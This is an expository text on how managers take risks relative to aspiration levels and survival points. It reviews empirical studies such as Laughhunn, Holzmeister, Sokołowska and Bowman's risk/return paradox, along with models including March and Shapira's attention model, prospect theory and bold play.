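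Managers distinguish risk taking, where skill or information can improve the odds, from gambling, where the odds are fixed from outside. Riabacke cites an earlier study in which 73% of managers believed that risk was manageable, and all twelve Swedish managers whom Riabacke questioned agreed. They ranked six responses to a risky problem from 1 (most preferred) to 6 (least preferred). Collecting more information came first, with an average rank of 1.7, and avoiding the risk came fifth, with 5.3.

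Managers' belief that they can improve the odds makes their insensitivity to probabilities look less foolish. If they can, an estimate made at the start describes the project only before anyone has worked on it. But managers who overestimate their control seldom discover their mistake through experience, because success from luck looks much like success from skill.

In *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* (1990), MacCrimmon and Wehrung studied more than 500 top executives using 13 measures of risk taking, based on theory, naturally occurring situations and attitudes. The most successful executives took the most risk, and the most mature were the most risk averse. Taking risks may have helped executives succeed, but the study doesn't establish this, because people who took large risks and lost are less likely to become top executives. A survey of top executives would therefore show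 some link between risk and success even if the risks had been foolish on average.

### Choices between losses

Laughhunn and colleagues inferred managers' attitudes to shortfall from their choices. They recruited 237 managers with 5 to 35 years of experience from 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, and got usable answers from 224. The target was always zero, meaning no gain or loss.

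A computer program first asked each manager to choose between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing, as in the previous section. Managers who took the gamble had an α below 1 in Fishburn's formula, and those who took the certain loss had an α above 1. Further questions narrowed down the value.

If a manager took the gamble, the program raised the probability *p* of losing $20 and increased the prize for winning to keep the mean at −$10. At *p* = 0.95, for instance, the gamble had a 95% chance of losing $20 and a 5% chance of winning $180. When a manager was indifferent between the gamble and the certain loss, the two had equal risk, so *p* × 20^α = 10^α and α = log(1/*p*)/log 2. A manager who was indifferent at *p* = 0.7 had an α of about 0.51. A manager who gambled at every *p* below 1 had an α of zero, which means that only the probability of a miss mattered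 to them.

Managers who preferred the certain loss faced a different comparison. One option was a small probability *p* of losing $20, and otherwise nothing. The other was an even chance of losing $10 or receiving an amount that made the two options' means equal. If a manager was indifferent between them, *p* × 20^α = ½ × 10^α, so indifference at *p* = ⅛ gives α = 2.

The method relies on Fishburn's assumption that results above the target do not affect risk. A manager who simply liked the small chance of winning $180 would therefore appear to have a low α. The opening choice avoids this problem because neither option can beat the target, and that choice alone determines whether α is above or below 1.

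Laughhunn and colleagues repeated the procedure with different stakes and averaged each manager's results. Of the 224 managers, 158 (71%) had an average α below 1, which means they were risk seeking below the target. About half had an average below ½, which is roughly the value at which the wide project in the opening example becomes safer than the narrow one if the target is $12 million.

The share of risk-seeking managers varied between the five groups in the study. In three groups, managers imagined investing their own money, with stakes between $10 and a few hundred dollars. In the other two, they decided on behalf of their companies. In the group with the largest stakes, where the ordinary choices involved losses of $1 million to $4 million, 41 of 75 managers (55%) were risk seeking, against 117 of 149 (79%) in the other four groups. Laughhunn and colleagues compared the whole distribution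 of α across the groups and found no significant difference, but a gap of 24 percentage points would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. The stakes may not be the cause, since this group came from West Germany and the Netherlands and about half its members were vice presidents or above. Still, this group's choices most resembled large corporate decisions, and its members were less inclined to gamble than the overall figure suggests.

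The same 75 managers also chose between a certain loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing. They had learned that losing $20 million would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. Laughhunn and colleagues state in their abstract that 64% of the managers switched to risk aversion. This overstates the change, because 64% is the share who were risk averse when ruin was possible, and many of those had been risk averse before. The reported totals and percentages imply the following numbers.

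| | Risk averse when ruin was possible | Risk seeking when ruin was possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk seeking with ordinary losses | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Risk averse with ordinary losses | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Total | 48 | 27 | 75 |

About half of the risk seekers became cautious, 7 cautious managers became risk seekers, and more than a third of the group were still willing to risk bankruptcy to avoid a certain loss. The possibility of ruin raised α for 59 of the 75 managers, including many whose α did not cross 1. Riabacke's managers described themselves as more cautious, and several said they would avoid all risk taking if their company's finances were poor.

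Senior managers also had higher values of α than junior ones, by about 0.4 with ordinary losses and 0.9 when ruin was possible, though the smaller difference was only weakly significant. This is roughly in line with MacCrimmon and Wehrung's finding that mature executives are more risk averse, and it suggests that the people who approve the largest projects give more weight to the size of a loss than their juniors do. Dutch managers had higher values than German ones. Years with the firm and education had no significant association with α.

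Laughhunn and colleagues pointed out that their sample was not random and that the choices were hypothetical. A manager who would choose to lose $4 million of an imaginary company's money might not do so in front of a real board. The choices also had fixed odds that no skill could change, which made them what managers call gambling. The interviews therefore suggest that the values of α may be a poor guide to projects that managers believe they can control.

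### Moving every result relative to the target

The target was zero throughout, so the choices between losses cannot show whether the target itself made managers gamble. Payne and colleagues, the same three researchers, tested this by raising or lowering every result by a fixed amount.

Suppose a wide gamble has equal chances of +$60, $0 and −$60, and a narrow one has equal chances of +$20, $0 and −$20. Adding $30 to every result gives the following gambles:

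- The wide gamble pays $90, $30 or −$30.
- The narrow gamble pays $50, $30 or $10, so it is certain to beat a target of zero.

Subtracting $30 instead gives these:

- The wide gamble pays $30, −$30 or −$90.
- The narrow gamble pays −$10, −$30 or −$50, so it is certain to miss.

Neither change affects the variance of either gamble, and the two means stay equal. A person who judges by mean and variance should therefore choose the same gamble every time, while a person who wants to reach zero should choose the narrow gamble after the addition and the wide one after the subtraction.

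Payne and colleagues ran three experiments with gambles of this kind, one of them with high-level managers. In the first, 30 Duke University students chose one gamble from each of 36 pairs, including pairs in which every result had been raised or lowered by $26 or $30. Across the experiments, such shifts could reverse people's choices. The effect depended on whether the shift was large enough to put every result of one gamble on the same side of zero while the other still had results on both sides. This is good evidence that the target was responsible, because crossing zero should have mattered less if people had only become bolder or more cautious as the amounts changed.

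However, people might treat losses differently without caring about targets other than zero. In *Further Tests of Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (1981), Payne, Laughhunn and Crum gave managers the same gambles but used instructions to set different targets. The managers' choices again supported the researchers' model. A target set by someone else can therefore change which gamble a manager takes, but this doesn't show that it changes which one the manager considers riskier.

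### What makes an investment look risky

In *What Drives Risk Perception?*, Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Each participant saw nine histograms of yearly investment returns, all with a mean of 6%, and rated each investment from 1 to 7 on how risky it was and how likely they would be to invest in it.

The histograms differed in three respects. The standard deviation was either 16% or 32%. The skewness, a measure of lopsidedness based on the third moment, was negative, zero or positive. The kurtosis, which reflects how much of the variation comes from extreme results, was either ordinary or high.

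Doubling the standard deviation had no significant effect on judged risk in either group. For professionals, the change was 0.04 points on the 7-point scale. This is surprising because standard deviation is the usual measure of risk in their industry, and many of them must have learned it as the definition.

Skewness did affect how risky professionals considered an investment. They rated positively skewed investments, which combine frequent modest losses with occasional large gains, 0.42 points riskier than symmetric ones. They rated negatively skewed investments, which combine frequent modest gains with occasional large losses, 0.26 points less risky than symmetric ones. This corresponds to considering gamble Y from the previous section (a likely small loss with a chance of a windfall) riskier than gamble X (a likely small gain with a chance of a large loss). Y is also riskier by probability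 of shortfall, but X is riskier by target semivariance, so these ratings do not support Mao's suggestion that semivariance describes how people think about risk.

In an exploratory comparison of nine measures by Holzmeister and colleagues, the probability of a loss predicted the ratings much better than the others, which included semivariance, expected loss and maximum loss. It explained 84.8% of the variation between the nine investments' average ratings among professionals and 78.7% among laypeople. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the comparison was exploratory and they describe only nine averages. They are also a poor guide to how individuals rated the investments. Among professionals, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis together explained only about 5% of the variation in individual ratings, after allowing for each person's average.

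When kurtosis was high, skewness no longer had a significant effect on judged risk. This strengthens the explanation that people respond to the probability of loss, because high kurtosis reduces the difference in that probability between skewed and symmetric investments.

Doubling the standard deviation still lowered professionals' willingness to invest by 0.35 points and laypeople's by 0.26, so participants must have noticed the wider spread even though they did not rate it as riskier. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that people asked about investing think of the alternative of taking no risk at all, which makes a wide spread look worse by comparison.

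These results seem to contradict Shapira's, since the managers he studied cared more about the size of a loss than its probability. How people receive the information may explain part of the difference. A histogram shows at a glance how many years end in a loss, whereas a manager in a meeting hears a single estimated percentage and may not trust it. Holzmeister's participants were also judging an imaginary financial product whose worst year could not bankrupt their employer.

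### Does a target define risk or only make it acceptable?

Holzmeister and colleagues gave their participants no target, so they could only use an obvious threshold such as zero. Sokołowska, Ducal and Chlebowska (2012), in *Aspiracje a ocena ryzyka i wybór* (Aspirations, risk judgment and choice), set different targets and measured risk judgments and choices separately.

In a first experiment, 72 employees of a Polish high-tech company imagined investing 100,000 złoty in shares. Half needed a return of 10% to pay for a very attractive holiday abroad, and the other half needed 20%. They saw price charts for three fictitious companies, rated the riskiness of each from 0 to 7, and chose between the companies in pairs. Company A's share price rose steadily, while company C's fluctuated much more and offered a chance of a higher return.

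| | Target of 10% | Target of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average judged risk of A | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| Average judged risk of C | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Share choosing C over A | 42% | 67% |

The higher target made people much more willing to choose C, but they still considered it far riskier than A. If risk meant the probability of missing one's own target, people who needed 20% should have rated A as very risky, because it gave them no real chance of the holiday, but they rated it 1.72 out of 7. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the target on judged risk, but it is very unlikely to have missed an effect large enough to make A seem riskier than C.

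The second experiment used 93 tournament bridge players, who imagined that their team was either 35 points ahead or 35 points behind halfway through a knockout match. For each of six deals, they chose between a nearly certain contract with a modest score and a riskier one with a higher score. Players who were behind chose the riskier contract more often in all six deals, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In one deal, 31% of them chose it, compared with 5% of players who were ahead. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance of success except in that deal, where the players who were ahead were more optimistic about the risky contract. The players estimated the chance of success and the number of lost tricks but didn't rate riskiness, so this experiment is less direct evidence that people's judgment of risk is separate from their choice.

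Sokołowska had found the same result in a 2006 study, and other researchers have found similar effects of targets on choice. In experiments by Heath, Larrick and Wu, cited by Sokołowska and colleagues, the share of people who preferred a gamble to a certain payment rose from 24% to 47% when they had a specific goal above that payment.

Lopes offered one explanation for this in *Between Hope and Fear*, a theory of risky choice that treats the target, or aspiration level, as a separate factor from the balance between security and potential gain. A person can then recognise that an option is dangerous and still choose it because no other option offers a chance of reaching the target. The penalty for failure in Diecidue and van de Ven's model works similarly.

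A manager who is behind on a target and defines risk as missing it would regard a bold project as the safer one, so pointing out the danger might help to restrain them. If the target only makes risk more acceptable, the manager already sees the danger, and more information about it may change little.

The experiments favour this second view, but they do not settle the question for managers. Judgments of risk can depend on circumstances. Holzmeister and colleagues cite *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) as showing that changing the alternatives can change how risky people perceive them to be. People also have a conventional idea of what makes shares risky, and a holiday fund may be too weak a reason to abandon it. The executives Mao interviewed were talking about a required rate of return on their companies' investments. Such a permanent standard could become part of what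 "risk" means inside a company, even if a temporary personal goal does not.

Individuals also differ in how much targets affect them. In *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, Schneider measured the preferences of 89 people among six lotteries, first without prizes and then with small real prizes. An easily reached target made slightly more than half of them more cautious, and a prize for only the two largest winners made the same people risk seeking. The rest did not respond to either.

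## Why distance from a target changes the risk taken

A manager who is slightly behind a target may need to take only a small risk to reach it. One who is far behind may need to take a large risk, but the company may also be so close to failure that a large risk could ruin it. Theories of risk taking differ on whether the need to catch up or the danger of failure has more influence on the manager's choice. The answer also depends on where the target is set, which in most organisations changes from year to year.

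### How an aspiration level is formed

Cyert and March expressed the aspiration level as a weighted average of three figures from the previous period:

*A*ₜ = *a*₁*A*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*P*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₃*C*ₜ₋₁

Here *A*ₜ₋₁ is the previous aspiration level, *P*ₜ₋₁ is the organisation's own result, and *C*ₜ₋₁ is the average result of comparable organisations. The weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ add up to 1. The larger *a*₁ is, the more slowly the aspiration level responds to new results.

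Suppose a company starts with an aspiration level of $12 million. It earns $10 million in the first year and $7 million in each of the next two, while its competitors earn $14 million every year. With weights of 0.5 on its previous aspiration level, 0.3 on its own earnings and 0.2 on its competitors' earnings, its aspiration level for the second year is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = $11.8 million. The table compares this adjustment with a slower one that uses weights of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. Its dollar figures are in millions.

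| Year | Result | Aspiration level (faster) | Performance gap | Aspiration level (slower) | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

The gap narrows in the third year although the company has not improved. If results stay the same, both versions eventually settle at $9.8 million, which leaves a permanent gap of $2.8 million. Aspirations fall after disappointment, as Simon expected, but comparison with competitors keeps them above the company's own results. A company that looked only at its own past would eventually be satisfied with $7 million.

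Managers also have reasons to depart from the formula. Keum and Eggers (2018), in *Setting the Bar*, point out that managers have a reason to set high targets, because investors and lenders use a company's published targets to decide where to put their money, and a reason to set low ones, because the same people later judge managers by them. They found that companies with high debt tended to set more ambitious targets in their annual earnings forecasts. Targets were also more ambitious where institutional shareholders held large blocks of shares, but more cautious where their holdings were small and short-lived. An indebted company may therefore have both a high target and a high risk of bankruptcy.

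Companies can also adjust their targets by changing which organisations they compare themselves with. Keum and Eggers cite experiments in which people playing a chief executive generally compared their company with similar ones, but tended to pick weaker ones when their own results were poor. However, two earlier studies that observed companies' targets directly found limited support for such adjustments and confirmed that past results and peers matter. The formula is therefore a reasonable first approximation.

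### How high the target should be

A higher target makes people search harder for something better, but searching can also leave them worse off. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, analysed this trade-off with a model in which each manager uses one of a very large number of methods. Payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Managers keep their method if its last payoff met the target and otherwise pick another at random. After each period, every method has a probability *q* of getting a new random payoff.

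The fixed target that gives the best long-run average performance is 1/(1 + √*q*), where *q* is the share of payoffs that change each period. If 1% change, the best target is 0.91. If 25% change, it is 0.67, because a very good method seldom lasts long enough to justify the search for it. At 25%, a target of 0.67 gives average performance of 0.67, while a target of 0.9 gives only 0.60, about the same as a target of 0.3. Too many managers keep searching when the target is 0.9, and too many settle for poor methods when it is 0.3.

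Searching in this model is itself a gamble. A manager with a target of 0.67 gives up a method that yields 0.6 for one that yields 0.5 on average. The gamble makes sense because the manager can keep a good method once they find it.

When managers compare themselves with the group's average, the best target is always that average. Because the average falls as conditions become more turbulent, managers can set the right target without knowing *q*. (A target expressed as a rank should usually become more demanding with turbulence.) This gives some support to the weight on peers in Cyert and March's formula, although Denrell and colleagues kept their targets fixed. They also cite research, begun by March in 1988, in which adjusting targets more slowly improves performance when risk taking depends on past results. If a target rises quickly after success, even a very good method can seem disappointing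 and lead managers to search needlessly for another.

Organisations can rarely replace everything they do in one step. Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, simulated organisations that change one element at a time, where the value of each element depends on the others. Such an organisation may have to accept worse results before reaching better ones. Each simulated organisation searches until it reaches its aspiration level and refuses any change that would take it below a survival point. Both levels are defined relative to the other organisations.

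Zeijen and colleagues illustrate this with Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry phone. After Apple and Google overtook it, the company added a clickable screen and an app store. But it was reluctant to give up its physical keyboard because it expected the change to hurt performance too much, and it never caught up.

In the simulations, the aspiration level mattered most in the short run, but only the survival point affected long-run performance. Groups of organisations that tolerated very large falls did best in the long run, provided their aspirations were not too low. But when organisations with different settings competed and poor performers risked elimination, those with moderate aspiration levels and survival points did best, since an organisation can benefit from a temporary fall only if it survives it.

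### When gambling is the best strategy

Someone below a target may have a sound reason to gamble. Suppose a casino gambler has 25 units, needs 100, and gets no benefit from finishing with less. Each bet pays even money and wins 45% of the time.

Staking everything twice turns 25 into 50 and then into 100, which succeeds with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The alternative is to bet one unit at a time until the money reaches 100 or runs out. The probability of success is then

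(*r*²⁵ − 1)/(*r*¹⁰⁰ − 1), where *r* = 0.55/0.45,

or about 3 in 10 million.

The difference comes from how much each gambler stakes in total, since each bet loses 10% of the stake on average. The bold gambler stakes 25 units and then, if the first bet wins, 50, for an average total of 47.5 units and an average loss of 4.75. The cautious gambler makes about 250 one-unit bets on average and loses almost all of the 25 units.

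The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that no strategy beats bold play in a game like this. Bold play means staking just enough to reach the goal, or everything if the gambler has less than that. A gambler with 90 units and a goal of 100 would therefore stake only 10. The stake depends on the distance from the goal, even though the gambler's taste for risk never changes.

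The result depends on the odds, however. If each bet wins 55% of the time, betting one unit at a time succeeds about 99% of the time, while staking everything twice succeeds only 30% of the time. Managers who believe their skill puts the odds in their favour therefore have a reason to take many small risks instead of one large one, if they have time. A deadline can remove that option, because a gambler allowed only two bets must stake everything both times to reach the target, whatever the odds.

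The case for bold play also depends on ignoring the size of the shortfall, because the average shortfall is 79.75 units with bold play and 75 with no betting.

Biologists apply the same reasoning to foraging animals. A small bird that needs a certain amount of energy to survive a winter night gains little from almost reaching it. Like a manager choosing between projects with normally distributed returns, the bird should therefore choose the more variable feeding place if it expects to get less than it needs, and the steadier one if it expects to get more. This is the energy budget rule, and it amounts to Roy's safety-first rule with starvation as the disaster.

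The evidence that animals follow the rule is stronger for avoiding risk than for seeking it. *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (Weber, Shafir and Blais, 2004) describes an analysis of 57 experiments with wasps, bees, fish and birds. In the 49 experiments where the animals could expect enough food, they avoided the variable option more as its variability increased relative to its mean. In the other eight, they preferred it more as its variability increased, but this result was only marginally significant.

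A similar argument applies to poverty, which some studies associate with avoiding risk and others with taking it. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on decision making* (2025) proposes that both can happen around a "cliff", a level of resources below which people cannot meet their basic needs. People just above it have reason to be cautious, because a small loss could push them below it. People far enough below it have reason to gamble, because further losses make little difference. An organisation's owners can face similar incentives around its survival point when somebody else bears any further losses.

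### March and Shapira's model of shifting attention

A manager usually has both a target to reach and a company to keep alive. March and Shapira built a model of this situation in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992). It has the following steps:

1. The organisation starts with a stock of resources.
2. In each period it makes a random gain or loss, which is added to the stock. As Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, explain, the draws are independent, but the stock reflects the whole history of past results. Mathematicians call such a process a random walk.
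3. Before each draw, the manager chooses how much risk to take, meaning the variance of the possible gains and losses.
4. If the stock falls to the survival point, the organisation fails and the process ends.

The variance a manager chooses depends on which reference point they focus on. When they focus on the aspiration level, they take a lot of risk if they are far below it and less as they approach it. They are most cautious just above it, because a small loss would take them below it again. Further above, they can lose more without falling below it, so they take more risk.

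Managers who focus on the survival point take more risk the more resources they have. Below the aspiration level, a loss therefore makes them more cautious, whereas it would make them bolder if they were focusing on the aspiration level.

In a simple version of the two rules, the survival point is 0, the aspiration level is 12, and gains and losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The manager sets the standard deviation at half the distance between the current stock and the reference point they are focusing on.

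| Stock of resources | Standard deviation, attention on aspiration level | Chance of failing next period | Standard deviation, attention on survival point | Chance of failing next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 34% | 1 | 2% |
| 6 | 3 | 2% | 3 | 2% |
| 11 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 5.5 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | almost 0 | 8 | 2% |

When the organisation's stock of resources is 2, a manager thinking about the aspiration level takes five times as much risk as one thinking about survival. When it is 6, both take the same risk. When it is 11, the manager thinking only about survival takes more risk, because the organisation has far more than it needs to survive. Thinking about survival therefore makes a manager more cautious only when the organisation is short of resources.

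Which rule is better depends on the odds and the time left. A manager with a stock of 2 who aims for 12 behaves like the bold gambler, which makes sense if the odds are bad or time is short. Protecting the last 2 units gives the manager more chances to recover, which is more useful if the odds are good.

The aspiration level may also move. In the earlier example, the faster-adjusting company's performance gap fell from $4.8 million to $3.8 million without any improvement in its results. A manager there who focused on the aspiration level would take less risk in the third year only because the target had come down. In *Adaptive aspirations*, Hu, Blettner and Bettis (2011) studied models that combine moving aspirations with attitudes to risk that change at very high and very low performance.

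### What draws a manager's attention

The model predicts little without a way to tell which reference point a manager will think about. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, propose that managers attend to whichever point is closer to actual performance. They also argue that having plenty of money, equipment and staff lowers a company's survival point, because the company can endure more bad years.

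Suppose two companies each have an aspiration level of $12 million and earn $9 million. The smaller one would fail if it earned less than $7 million, and the larger one if it earned less than $1 million. The smaller company is $3 million below its aspiration level but only $2 million above its survival point, so its managers should become cautious. The larger company is also $3 million below its aspiration level but is $8 million above its survival point, so its managers should take more risk. Audia and Greve tested this prediction on Japanese shipbuilders.

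Wennberg and colleagues also expect age to matter. The longer people have run a business, the more committed they become to it and the harder it is to use its resources elsewhere. They may then try to grow the business out of trouble when closing it would be safer. Near the survival point, the cautious choice can be to close the business or carry on unchanged, and a researcher who looks only at surviving businesses would miss the closures.

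Other studies suggest that the reference point people attend to changes with circumstances. In *The Liability of Leading*, a study of contestants in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, leaders attended to their aspiration point, while those behind shifted between aspiration and survival. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated a personal aspiration level and then made six risky choices in a row. Their main reference point was at first the aspiration level, but later it was the amount they had started with. The starting amount is neither of March and Shapira's reference points, so a model with only two may be too simple for decisions made over several periods.

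If managers differ in what they pay attention to, their average response to a shortfall need not change steadily as the shortfall grows. *Motivation and Ability* proposes that the motivation to take risks first rises with the shortfall, then levels off, and then rises again. It also separates motivation from ability, which matters most near failure. When a company stops investing, its managers may have become cautious, or they may still want to take risks but be unable to borrow the money.

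### Four explanations of risk taking below a target

March and Shapira's model combines two tendencies that older theories treat separately. Problemistic search and prospect theory explain why people below a target can take more risk, while threat rigidity explains why they can take less. Lopes's theory also allows for both.

**Problemistic search** is the search for solutions that a missed target triggers. In Cyert and March's account, people first look close to the problem and to what they already do, and search more widely only if that fails. Changes should therefore be bolder when the shortfall is large or persistent than when it is small. The theory gives a stronger reason to expect change below a target than to expect risk-taking, because the search may find a safe solution. For example, a manager who misses a profit target may solve the problem by finding a cheaper supplier.

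**Prospect theory**, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains risk taking by how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In an example Lopes bases on their work, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But many would rather face an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain, even though the gamble costs more on average.

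Both choices follow if each additional dollar matters less than the one before, whether it is gained or lost. If the value of an amount is its square root, a certain $3,000 has a value of 54.8, and an 80% chance of $4,000 has a value of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. People would then choose the certain amount when these are gains and the gamble when they are losses. In prospect theory, losses also count for more than equal gains, and people do not weight outcomes exactly by their probabilities. For example, the difference between certainty and a high probability matters more to them than an equal difference between moderate probabilities.

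Researchers often apply the theory to organisations by using the aspiration level as the reference point. This is an extra assumption, because Kahneman and Tversky usually used a person's present position. It matters because a company that earned $9 million against a target of $12 million has made a gain compared with where it started but a loss compared with its target.

How much risk such a company takes also depends on whether its managers can choose the size of the gamble. Suppose the square-root rule applies, losses count double, and the managers can make an even-money bet with a 50% chance of winning. Managers who are $3 million short would prefer to bet $5 million, and those $9 million short would prefer to bet $15 million. But if the only available bet is $1 million, it becomes less attractive as the shortfall grows, and managers who are $9 million short hardly care whether they take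 it. The common prediction that a larger shortfall leads to more risk therefore holds only if larger gambles are available.

**Lopes's theory** starts from an objection to explaining risk-taking by how people value amounts. Lopes argues that "risk averse" behaviour in such a theory has nothing to do with an aversion to risk. It happens for the same sort of reason that the difference between one pound and two feels larger than the difference between ten and eleven. Lopes thought hopes and fears had to be part of the explanation.

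One of the theory's two factors, the balance between security and potential gain, is a lasting disposition, while the other, the aspiration level, depends on a person's immediate needs and opportunities. When the possible results are gains, the two factors often favour the same choice. A certain $3,000, for example, is secure and may also meet the person's aspiration level. When the possible results are losses, the factors favour different choices, because the gamble offers the only chance of losing nothing but also carries the worst possible loss. Audia and Greve conclude that choices below a target should therefore be less stable, and more often cautious, than prospect theory implies.

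Lopes drew on research by David McClelland, who let people choose how far to stand from a peg when throwing rings at it. Those with a strong desire to achieve tended to choose a moderate distance, where they had about a one in three chance of succeeding. But in games of pure chance, children with the same desire preferred the safest bets. This difference fits the distinction managers make between taking risks and gambling, and is hard to explain only by how people value amounts.

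Barry Staw and colleagues proposed the theory of **threat rigidity** in 1981. As Audia and Greve describe it, people who see poor results as a threat to their vital interests become anxious, take in less information and find it harder to consider new courses of action. They become cautious because they cannot think of risky alternatives, whereas a security-minded person in Lopes's theory can think of them but rejects them. Rigidity may not make the organisation safer, because if poor results come from a change in the market, carrying on as before may be the most dangerous course.

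The four theories make different predictions at different distances from the target.

| | Just below the target | Far below the target | Near failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problemistic search | Small changes close to current practice | Wider search and bolder changes | No separate prediction |
| Prospect theory | Gambles large enough to make up the loss | Larger gambles, if available | No separate prediction; failure is another large loss |
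| Lopes's theory | A safe option if it reaches the target, otherwise some pull towards a gamble | Unstable choices, because security and the target conflict | Caution among people who put security first |
| Threat rigidity | Little change unless the shortfall looks threatening | Less risk and more reliance on familiar responses | Least risk and least flexibility |

The theories differ least just below the target, where many organisations spend most of their time, and most near failure. Companies near failure are usually also far below their targets, so it is hard to separate the effect of missing a target from the effect of possible ruin by studying only struggling companies. Researchers can instead compare companies that have equal shortfalls but different resources, as Audia and Greve did, or change what people think about while keeping their position the same.

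### Experiments that steered attention

Ross took the second approach in four randomised controlled experiments, which directed participants' attention to either the aspiration level or the survival point.

In the first experiment, participants thinking about the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below that level than when above it. Among those thinking about survival, the effect reversed. In the fourth experiment, the amount of risk participants took showed the same reversal.

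The second and third experiments tested people who had few resources left. Close to the survival point, participants thinking about the aspiration level were more likely to choose the risky option than those thinking about survival. When resources were scarce, participants who focused on the aspiration level again took more risk, and the difference grew as resources became scarcer. This matches the top row of the table for March and Shapira's model, where a manager with a stock of 2 takes far more risk when thinking about the aspiration level.

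These results count against any theory in which people judge every choice from a single fixed reference point. Prospect theory can explain them if the reference point moves with attention, because a person who compares their position with bankruptcy has a gain to protect. The results also fit Lopes's theory if thinking about survival makes security more important, and they fit threat rigidity if thinking about survival makes people anxious. The experiments are good evidence that attention changes risk taking, but they do not show which mental process is responsible.

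In Laughhunn, Payne and Crum's study, the possibility of ruin made only about half of the risk-seeking managers cautious. Attention may also explain this result, because the others may have kept thinking about how to avoid the certain loss. But Ross's participants looked where the experiment directed them, while a manager's attention depends on budgets, bonuses and what the board asks about. A company that reviews its sales target every week and its solvency once a year makes the target much easier to think about than solvency.

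Even a manager focused constantly on survival will avoid only the risks that threaten the company itself. If an accident would mainly harm customers or the public, and the company could afford to pay for it, the survival point gives the manager little reason for caution. Managers of a large company that is well behind its target but far from bankruptcy then have a motive to take the risk and little fear that it will ruin the company.

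## Whether firms below their targets take more risk

In an experiment, a researcher can give people a target and see what they do when they fall short of it. Researchers who study real companies seldom know the target and often have to infer how much risk a company took from how much its profits later varied. Both problems affected the first large body of evidence, which seemed to show that less successful companies take more risk.

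### Bowman's paradox

According to finance theory, managers who dislike risk will accept a risky project only if they expect it to return more on average. Companies with more variable profits should therefore earn more on average. In *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, Bowman (1980) found that within most industries these companies earned less.

Bowman used data on 1,572 companies in 85 industries from 1968 to 1976. For each company he calculated the average and variance of its return on equity, which is after-tax profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company. He then split the companies in each industry at the median of each measure. If average return and variance were unrelated, companies high on one measure and low on the other should be about as common as companies high or low on both. They were more common in 56 industries, less common in 21 and equally common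 in 8. Michael Treacy repeated the analysis with a different database and found a negative relationship between average return and variance in 43 of 54 industries, or 39 after allowing for company size.

The tendency was widespread but not strong. When Bowman pooled the companies from nine industries, 175 of 295 (59%) combined high profits with low variance or low profits with high variance, compared with about half expected by chance. The finding may also depend partly on the period he studied. *Dynamic and risk measurement perspectives on bowman's risk-return paradox for strategic management* (Fiegenbaum and Thomas, 1986) found that the pattern held in the 1970s but was not stable over time.

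The paradox is consistent with the evidence from stock markets. Investors pay more for shares in a company with high and steady profits, so their return on the price they paid can be modest even when the company's return on its own capital is high.

One of Bowman's explanations was that less profitable companies make riskier commitments because their results are poor, while profitable companies have no need to. He described this as a version of problemistic search. Later researchers developed the idea with prospect theory. They argued that a company below its target accepts risky projects even if their expected return is low, while one above its target accepts them only if it is high. Bowman's pattern would appear if enough companies behaved this way.

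Bowman also offered explanations that do not involve targets. Good management may make profits both higher and steadier, and so may dominating a market. Profitable companies can also smooth their reported profits, for example by moving advertising from a bad year to a good one or by adjusting reserves against unpaid bills. *Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?* proposes another explanation, based on the vulnerability of weaker firms. Nine-year averages cannot separate these explanations, because they do not show whether a company's poor results came before or after it took risks.

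### How chance can produce the same pattern

Bowman also pointed out that an occasional loss both lowers a company's average profit and raises the variance of that profit, which he called "something approaching a mathematical tautology". Suppose every company in an industry is identical. Each year it earns a return of 12% with probability 0.9 and loses 8% with probability 0.1, so its true mean is 10%. Luck alone gives the following results over nine years.

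| Bad years out of nine | Share of companies | Measured mean (%) | Measured variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 12.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 9.8 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 17% | 7.6 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 4% | 5.3 | 88.9 |

All the companies took the same risk, but a researcher who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the best companies took the least risk.

The cause is skewness in the yearly returns. Among identical companies whose years are independent, the covariance between the measured mean and the measured variance is, apart from a small correction, the third central moment of returns divided by the number of years. If the rare results are losses, this moment is negative and Bowman's pattern appears. The pattern reverses if the rare results are windfalls, because the lucky companies then have both the highest means and the highest variances, and it disappears if returns are symmetric.

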